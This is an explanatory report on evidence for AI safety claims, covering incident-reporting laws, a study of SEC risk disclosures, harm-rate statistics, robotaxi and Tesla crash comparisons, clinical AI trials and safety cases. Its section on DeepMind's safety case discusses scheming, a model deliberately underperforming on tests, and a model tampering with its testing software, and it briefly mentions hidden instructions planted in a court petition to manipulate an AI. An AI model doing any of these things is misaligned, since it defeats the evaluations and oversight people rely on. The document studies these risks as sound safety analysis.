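The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, both require incident reports, but for very different events. Sidhu and colleagues set out the definitions and deadlines.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models |
| What | An event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
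| To whom | Market surveillance authorities | The California Office of Emergency Services |
| How fast | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

If the clinics were in the EU and the assistant counted as high-risk, the heart attack death would fall under the ten-day rule. Under California's SB 53, nobody would have to report it, because bad advice to one patient is not on the list. SB 53 does cover one kind of event in which nobody has yet been harmed, a model deceiving its own developer. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act applied only to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

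Compulsory reporting can't capture every harm, because a company can't report one that it hasn't linked to its product. In the example with 300 harms, people connected 30 with the assistant, and the database received 3. A law that brought in all 30 would raise the count tenfold but still miss 270.

The public may not see the reports either. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Act requires companies to send them to authorities but not to publish them. The paper instead uses companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which are both compulsory and public.

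### A study of 9,001 incidents

Companies registered with the SEC must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

One study combined records from the AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. It kept an event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. This excluded the monitor's hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, but harms alleged in lawsuits counted. To remove duplicates, the study merged records that cited the same article and used language models to compare the rest, with instructions to keep two records separate when in doubt. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 then assigned each incident to one of MIT's 24 risk types and looked for the same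 types in 18,229 filings. Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings both before and after the event.

In 950 cases, or half, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mention no harm from AI.

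Disclosure has become more common. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But much of the disclosure is vague, and one of the sentences that counted was Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. (They may have admitted others elsewhere, since the researchers checked only SEC filings.)

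The figure of one half depends on how finely the researchers matched risks. If a mention of any AI harm had counted as disclosure, only 26% of incidents would have gone undisclosed. The language model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents, so coding errors are probably not the main problem. The source material is a bigger problem, because all three databases depend on the media, which pay most attention to large companies in English-speaking countries. The study also leaves out private firms such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Google's parent, Alphabet. Failing to disclose a risk isn't necessarily illegal, because even a harm that is serious for its victims can be trivial for investors.

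The study gives buyers a reason not to be reassured by a company's silence, but it doesn't estimate how often AI causes harm.

### What incident reports do well

One verified case refutes a claim of zero harm, even if people report few cases. A database entry alone isn't enough, because it may record only an allegation, but critics can use it to find the sources.

Incident reports also reveal failures that test designers didn't think of. Atherton's list for the summer of 2026 includes a robotaxi that reportedly caught fire after driving over a firework, another that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a petition to a Brazilian labour court with hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system. Such entries are more useful to other companies when they are detailed. "Patient dies after chatbot advises rest" is a warning, but an engineer needs a detail like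 "flags waited in order of arrival" to know what to change. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the general databases don't require entries to record how an AI agent failed, and proposes a registry that would.

Readers can also use a dated report to check whether a company corrects its mistakes. After an accident in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot after early problems. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The AIID makes later checks easier by marking some repeats as "variants", which are new incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

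Suppose the triage company announces that it now sorts flags by urgency. If another patient then dies while a flag waits behind eight minor complaints, the correction either failed or never reached that clinic. A year without such a report would be much weaker evidence that the correction worked. If people report only 1% of these deaths, there is a 60% chance that fifty more could occur without any becoming public. The clinics should ask for the queue's log, which records how long every flag has waited since the change.

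## Measured rates of harm in real use

A company can use the logs of its own deployment to measure the rate of harm, which incident databases can't do. It can follow up with users, count the harm it finds and divide by the amount of use. This is the most direct evidence for a safety claim, but the result depends on several choices that aren't visible in the final figure and can change it severalfold.

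### The four parts of a harm rate

A harm rate needs a defined event, a way to detect it, a measure of exposure and a comparable baseline.

The clinics already have a definition of serious harm, but whoever counts the cases also needs a rule for those whose severity becomes clear only later. Fortune (2026) describes a July 2025 crash in which a Tesla hit an SUV while turning right at 2 miles an hour. Tesla first reported only property damage, then amended the report to say a victim had gone to hospital.

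To detect harm, the triage company might message every patient after 30 days. That would miss the worst cases, because patients who have died can't reply. The company would find many more of these cases by matching the conversation logs to hospital and death records.

A harm rate and its baseline have to use the same units. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, gives an example from American roads in 2022. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Using 1.9 instead would make the taxis look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

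The triage company also has to look equally hard for harm from the assistant and from the old telephone line, or the comparison will favour whichever it checked less.

### What a year without harm proves

Suppose the company follows up all one million conversations and finds no serious harm. The true rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

If each conversation independently has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance that *n* conversations all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

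(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

If no harm is found in a million conversations, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 3 in a million, which is within the company's claimed limit of 10 in a million.

That assumes the company detects every harm. If it detects only a share *d* of them, the rule limits the rate of detected harm, and the limit on actual harm is 3/(n·d). If it detects one harm in ten, a year with no detected cases is compatible with up to 30 serious ones, three times the claimed limit. To support its claim, the company would need three such years, or one year with no detected cases while detecting at least 30% of harms.

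The same method works when some cases have been detected. For each number of cases detected in a year, the table gives the largest true annual average that is still plausible at 95% confidence.

| Cases detected in a million conversations | Upper limit if the company detects every case | Upper limit if it detects one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 63 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 92 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 105 |
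| 10 | 17.0 | 170 |

Even with perfect detection, the company can show that it meets its limit of ten cases only if it finds four or fewer. A critic can reject the claim only if the count is sixteen or more. Any count from five to fifteen leaves the question open for another year.

Undetected harm remains a problem even with very large numbers of interactions. Hippocratic AI reports 323 million patient interactions without harm. If the company would have detected every harm, that record puts the rate below 1 in 108 million. If it would have detected only one harm in a thousand, the limit is about 1 in 108,000, close to what the triage company claims after a single year.

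### Why deaths on the road take so many miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

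Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even more miles. RAND put the distance needed to show a 20% improvement at 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). That paper says the models behind such figures use a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. Driverless Future makes a smaller correction by counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, because a single crash can kill several people and a count of deaths therefore overstates how often human drivers fail. This lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

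Neither correction affects Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that test driving alone can't establish a low death rate before a company releases its cars. The more important caveat is that Kalra and Paddock assume the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025).

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's example. It doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At RAND's average rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just be distinguishable from the human average.

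### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo can say more about them.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is the least certain. It rests on only about three Waymo crashes, so given chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were also serious, the reduction would fall to 90%. The last row rests on about 180 crashes, so a few more or fewer would hardly change the result.

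Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from state police records and mileage data for the counties where its taxis run. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, they weighted the human crash rate by where the taxis drive. They counted every crash in which a taxi was hit or hit something on the road, whoever was at fault.

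The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three quarters instead of 82%. Waymo didn't make the same adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so it may be understating its advantage in those categories.

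Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the baseline. Its injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix.

This evidence comes from Waymo itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Waymo also lets anyone download its mileage data and list of crashes, and it has published its methods in peer-reviewed papers.

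The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's taxis driving without a human, over about 50 million miles. The taxis had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

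The IIHS's injury result is very close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring because the two groups built their baselines separately. The institute does have some connection to Waymo, whose page quotes the IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". The results vary more by city. The IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data.

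The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The law requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo published its driverless mileage. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former rival, and ten involving Zoox, but did not have the mileage to calculate a rate for either company.

### What critics of the Waymo figures dispute

Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote in January 2026 that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human." The IIHS study came later but didn't settle the question. Both comparisons are with all human drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars. Somebody choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi would want to know how it compares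 with a sober professional driver.

Waymo accepts that a comparison with taxi drivers would be useful, but says no public data exist on their crashes and mileage. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. The study couldn't separate out drunk drivers.

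Waymo's taxis didn't use freeways during the IIHS study. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Both comparisons exclude freeways for human drivers too, so they are fair for the roads they cover, but they can't show how the taxis would perform at 70 miles an hour. They also don't cover snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates.

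Empty seats can't explain much of the 82% drop in injuries, although Waymo's taxis often drive with nobody inside to injure. Waymo says that its count includes people outside the taxi, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS figures but calls being safer than human drivers "an unlivable standard". Its objection is about how safe the cars should have to be, and crash counts can't settle that question. Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to show that its taxis are "safe enough".

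### Tesla's comparison and its baseline

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human watches the road and takes over when necessary. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page has reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make FSD eight times safer.

Reuters (2026) found that when Tesla compared its crash rate with the American average, it counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off. The average came from crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla had used the same method for an earlier claim that its driver-assistance systems were ten times safer. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid that earlier comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the average, and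 the ratio fell to about three.

Benedetti warned that even three was too generous, because the cars and drivers also differ. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, and newer cars of every make have automatic braking and other features that prevent crashes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports company data showing that manually driven Teslas without active safety features went about 855,000 miles between major collisions, 30% further than the American average. Something other than FSD or the safety features must account for that part of the gap, such as the drivers, the roads or the way Tesla counts.

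A better baseline is a similar Tesla with its safety features on and FSD off. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, made that comparison for highways in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a review of Tesla's November 2025 report. Teslas went 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD on and 5 million with only the safety features, so FSD's advantage fell from about 5.9 times to 1.8.

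Even that comparison favours FSD if drivers use it on easier roads. The clinics could have the same problem. If patients with chest pain prefer to phone a nurse and patients with colds prefer the chatbot, the chatbot will have a lower rate of harm even if it gives worse advice to both groups. FSD also switches off in some difficult conditions, such as sun glare, and the driver may take over just before a crash. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses thirty seconds.

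Tesla's count may omit some of the worst crashes because it depends on data that the car transmits automatically. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the damage was so severe. He concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous than driving without it, or might not, and that we can't tell which from Tesla's report.

Tesla agrees that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct. It says it chose the towing data because they came closest to its own definition of a major collision. It also says the limits of the national figures could bias the result in either direction, but it keeps the underlying crash data secret, so outsiders can't measure the bias. Two US senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage and the methods behind their public safety claims, in a letter published in June by Senator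 Markey's office (2026).

Tesla has also offered European regulators the record on its *Article 39* page, which lists over 793,000 miles of test driving in eight countries and no collisions "due to" FSD's performance. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. Even if Tesla had counted collisions of every cause and still found none, the record couldn't rule out a collision rate two and a half times the one Tesla gives for the average American driver.

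Tesla's critics can make similar mistakes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles for Tesla's own driverless taxis. That looks much worse than one collision per 660,000 miles, but the 24 come from federal reports, which can include crashes too minor to require a tow. Someone would have to sort them by severity, as the IIHS did for Waymo, before comparing them with human drivers' crashes.

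### Controlled rollouts

Most of these arguments are about whether the human drivers were comparable. A company can avoid them by deciding at random who gets the AI system first. In a controlled rollout, the triage company would give the assistant to a randomly chosen 500 of the 1,000 clinics and leave the other 500 on the telephone line for a year. The two groups would probably have similar patients, staff and flu seasons, so a large difference in harm could be attributed to the assistant. The company could then give the assistant to the remaining clinics.

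It is usually better to randomise clinics or doctors than individual patients, since a nurse who has learned something from the assistant can't forget it for the next caller. This has a cost, because patients of the same nurse tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. With *m* patients per nurse and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, a trial loses precision as if its sample had shrunk by a factor of

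1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 91 patients each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.9, so 9,000 patients are worth fewer than 5,000.

Rare harms remain hard to measure. Suppose the telephone line leads to 30 serious cases per million calls and the assistant to 15. Over a year, with half a million patients in each group, the company would expect 15 cases in the telephone group and 7.5 in the assistant group. Even though the assistant had halved the harm, the company would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting a statistically significant result.

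### Penda Health's trials in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested an assistant called AI Consult, which runs on an OpenAI model. It reads the notes a clinician types during a visit and alerts the clinician to possible mistakes, and the clinician decides what to do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics where some clinicians had an AI decision support tool and others didn't. According to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, the clinicians were assigned at random. Independent physicians then rated visits for errors. OpenAI reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

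OpenAI funded the study, according to UCSF, and several of its employees, including Rahul Arora and Karan Singhal, co-authored it. Independent raters reduce the risk of bias, but the choice of outcome matters too. An error identified by a physician rater may not have harmed the patient. A physician who rates a visit from its record may also mistake better notes for better care, and a tool that prompts clinicians while they type is likely to improve their notes.

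A later trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors in Kenya, at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days for each of the 9,691 patients enrolled. None of the authors lists an affiliation with OpenAI, though three work for Penda.

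Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups saw patients at different clinics in different proportions. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients had officers with the tool and 401 didn't.

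Notes improved, and the experts judged that diagnoses and treatment plans did too. The earlier finding about errors may therefore have been correct. The improvement may have been too small to change how many patients got better within two weeks, or it may have come in cases where it didn't affect this. Clinicians also failed to use some of the tool's good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

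Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool "was safe". Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But with no related cases among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,560 on the rate, more than sixty times the triage company's limit. Agweyu and colleagues are more careful later in the paper, writing that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence." They cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

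In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest credits AI Consult with the referral that led to a diagnosis of a heart defect. The story may well be true, and it is consistent with the trial because a single success can occur with almost any average effect.

### Harms that the count leaves out

Some harms appear only after a study has ended. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on the tool for years could lose some of their own skill, which a 14-day follow-up can't detect. At the triage clinics, that harm might not show up until the assistant breaks down and a nurse has to judge chest pain alone.

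Other harm falls on people who aren't being tracked. If the assistant sends 2% of its users to hospital unnecessarily, emergency departments will see 20,000 extra patients a year. Someone else with a stroke may wait longer as a result, but the assistant's logs won't show it because that person never used the assistant. Crash counts have the same gap, since a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance may hurt someone without hitting anything. The senators' letter asks NHTSA to collect reports of such events.

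Measured rates are weakest as evidence about disasters, because the rule of three assumes that harms occur independently, and a faulty update reaches every clinic at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance each year of an update that seriously harms 10,000 patients before anyone notices. That averages 200 cases a year, twenty times the company's limit, yet 98% of years would pass without any. No realistic amount of safe use would reveal the risk, so the company would have to examine how it tests and releases updates to find it.

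Updates also weaken the evidence about ordinary harm, because they break the assumption that Strigini identified. Waymo combines all its driverless miles across many software versions, and says that separating them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Recent versions account for most of those miles, since its taxis now drive far more than they used to. The Nairobi trial tested a 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for that time.

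If the triage company's supplier updates the model every month, each version handles about 83,000 conversations. A month without harm shows only that the rate is below 1 in 28,000, which isn't enough to support the claim of 1 in 100,000. Pooling the year's data can hide a bad version. A version that seriously harmed 1 patient in 20,000 would cause about four cases in its month. If the other eleven versions caused none, the company would still meet its limit for the year. The company could keep a random tenth of the clinics on the old version for a few weeks after each update. Those clinics would handle too few conversations to measure serious harm, but enough to reveal a sudden change in something common, such as the share of chest pain cases that the assistant flags for a nurse.

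## Joining the evidence in a safety case

The triage company could now have a test score, a university's report, an audit of its nurses' queue and a year of follow-up data. Each covers part of the company's safety claim, and a safety case explains how they fit together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Other fields, including healthcare and high-rise building safety, have since adopted it.

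### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a top claim, which is the conclusion the company wants readers to accept. The company breaks it into subclaims, smaller statements that would together establish it, and supports those with evidence such as test results and logs. In the argument, the company explains why the evidence is enough for each subclaim and why the subclaims are enough for the top claim. The company also lists its assumptions and any defeaters (reasons the argument might fail).

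For the clinics, the top claim could be that the assistant contributes to at most ten cases of serious harm in a year of one million conversations. A small safety case might divide that limit among three causes.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that the assistant misses outright lead to at most four serious cases | Tests on written cases and on transcripts of old calls | Real patients describe their symptoms much as in the tests |
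| Flags that a nurse reads too late lead to at most four | An audit of 60 flags, and the queue's log | Every clinic has a nurse on duty |
| Everything else, such as bad advice about medicines, leads to at most two | A search for other hazards, and follow-up of patients after 30 days | The supplier doesn't change the model |

The argument is that these causes cover every way the assistant can contribute to serious harm, and that four, four and two add up to ten. Safety cases often leave out this kind of argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument between them. If the triage company rested its claim directly on its result of 97 out of 100, it would not have to explain why tidy written cases are a good guide to how the assistant will handle frightened patients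 typing at night.

Suppose the auditor found that nurses had opened all 60 sampled flags within ten minutes, and the company concluded that they deal with flags in time. A critic replies that some nurses open flags only to stop the timer. This is an undercutting defeater, because it means the opening times can't establish whether nurses deal with flags in time, but it doesn't show that they are late. Hospital records of five serious cases after late flags would be a rebutting defeater, because the subclaim would be false.

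The company can try to rebut the defeater, for example by comparing when a nurse opened each flag with when the nurse first messaged the patient, or by changing the software so that only a reply stops the timer. If it does neither, the doubt stays in the case, and the company should estimate how much harm could be going unnoticed and explain why it accepts that risk.

### Two errors in adding up evidence

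Suppose a safe assistant always passes the company's test and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 10. The university also reports a pass, which would have a ratio of 10 by itself. It is tempting to multiply the two and get 100, but the correct formula is

LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × P(E₂ | claim true, E₁) / P(E₂ | claim false, E₁).

The last fraction equals 10 only if the results are independent given the claim. This means that once we know whether the assistant is safe or dangerous, learning the first result doesn't change the probability of the second.

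If the university ran the company's own 100 cases again, a dangerous assistant that had passed once would nearly always pass again. If 95% did, the second pass would have a ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the two passes together would have a ratio of 10.5. A reader who began at even odds and counted each pass at a ratio of 10 would put the chance of a dangerous assistant at 1%, when it is about 9%. If the university wrote new cases in the same clear style, perhaps 40% of the dangerous assistants that passed the first test would pass the second, for a combined ratio of 25. Results can also depend on each other because the tests share a grader or a definition of "emergency", or because the model recognises both as tests.

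The other error is to judge a whole argument by the strength of its parts. Suppose the company is 90% sure of each of its three subclaims. If the argument needs all of them and they are independent, the chance that it holds is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%.

If the company is 90% sure of each of ten independent subclaims, it can be only 35% sure that all ten are true. To be 90% sure of an argument with three independent subclaims, it would have to be about 96.5% sure of each. If it is 90% sure of each of three subclaims that aren't independent, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 70%, if no two are ever false together, to 90%, if they are always false together. The top claim might still be true when the argument fails, for instance if late flags led to five serious cases and everything else to only two.

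These calculations are better for detecting overconfidence than for producing a figure to advertise. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer but don't test the technique through an experiment or a historical study.

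### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The six reviewers, from City St George's, University of London, and two AI risk organisations, Arcadia Impact and SaferAI, spent about four person-months on the review.

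DeepMind's top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it was misaligned. DeepMind argues that, to do severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this combination.

This structure is promising because the case holds if the model lacks either ability. If each ability had an independent 90% chance of being missing, the chance that the model lacked at least one would be 99%. But all the tests rely on the model having tried. A model that did badly on purpose could make both abilities look absent, so both parts of the argument could fail together. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

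The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method in which authors and reviewers search for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink. Then they checked each step's logic, worked out their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three structured arguments against the safety case, called counter-cases. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review was partly a demonstration of the method.

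Many of the gaps the reviewers found were about what DeepMind was claiming. It hadn't defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release or whether it was only research.

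The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which DeepMind used to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after a bad software release. Neither incident involved stealth. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, whereas most of DeepMind's paper is about deliberate scheming. But the top claim covers all severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage is a fair counterexample to the premise about oversight.

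The eleven tests of situational awareness also provided less evidence than their number suggested, because nine measured essentially the same ability. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. If each distinct test had a likelihood ratio of 2, eleven would give a combined ratio of about 2,000, while three would give 8. The reviewers declined to publish such ratios because the inputs would be too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

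The reviewers acknowledge that they held what may have been a research paper to the standard for a release decision. DeepMind clarified the top claim and had a chance to comment on a draft but otherwise took little part in the review, so some of the missing analysis may exist privately. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and for setting it out unusually clearly, and they regard the gaps as typical of the field.

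### Why product tests aren't enough

In their third counter-case, Barrett and colleagues argue that test results alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm, however good the tests are. They describe four ways a case built only on tests can fail.

- The company may change the model after testing it, and without strict control of changes, the results don't carry over to the new version.
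- The testing software may be faulty, or a model deployed inside the company may have tampered with it.
- Nobody may have the authority to stop a release when there is commercial pressure to go ahead.
- The people who run the tests may lack the skill to notice mistakes, or may be afraid to report them.

None of these would necessarily show up in a score, so the reviewers also want evidence about the company's procedures and organisation. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already expect this kind of evidence.

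Their other argument is that testing would take too many trials. Safety engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion realistic trials without a failure.

Feakins and colleagues object to most safety cases for advanced AI because developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release if their tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because the test planes didn't crash. A safety case should therefore start at the beginning of development and continue until the system is retired.

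Feakins, like Bloomfield, works in safety assurance, a field that would benefit from more demand for its methods. The argument is still convincing for rare disasters, such as a faulty update that reaches every clinic at once. It is less convincing for the triage assistant's everyday harms, which the company can count by following up patients, even if its procedures are disorganized.

### The Nimrod and the case for a conclusion already reached

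On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case was finished the year before without resolving this danger.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Haddon-Cave, was scathing about that safety case. According to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years to write, cost over £400,000, and was fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

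In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the RAF had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base had helped to write it, and very few knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, with 40% of the risks not properly dealt with, including the one that proved fatal. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, and called them "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

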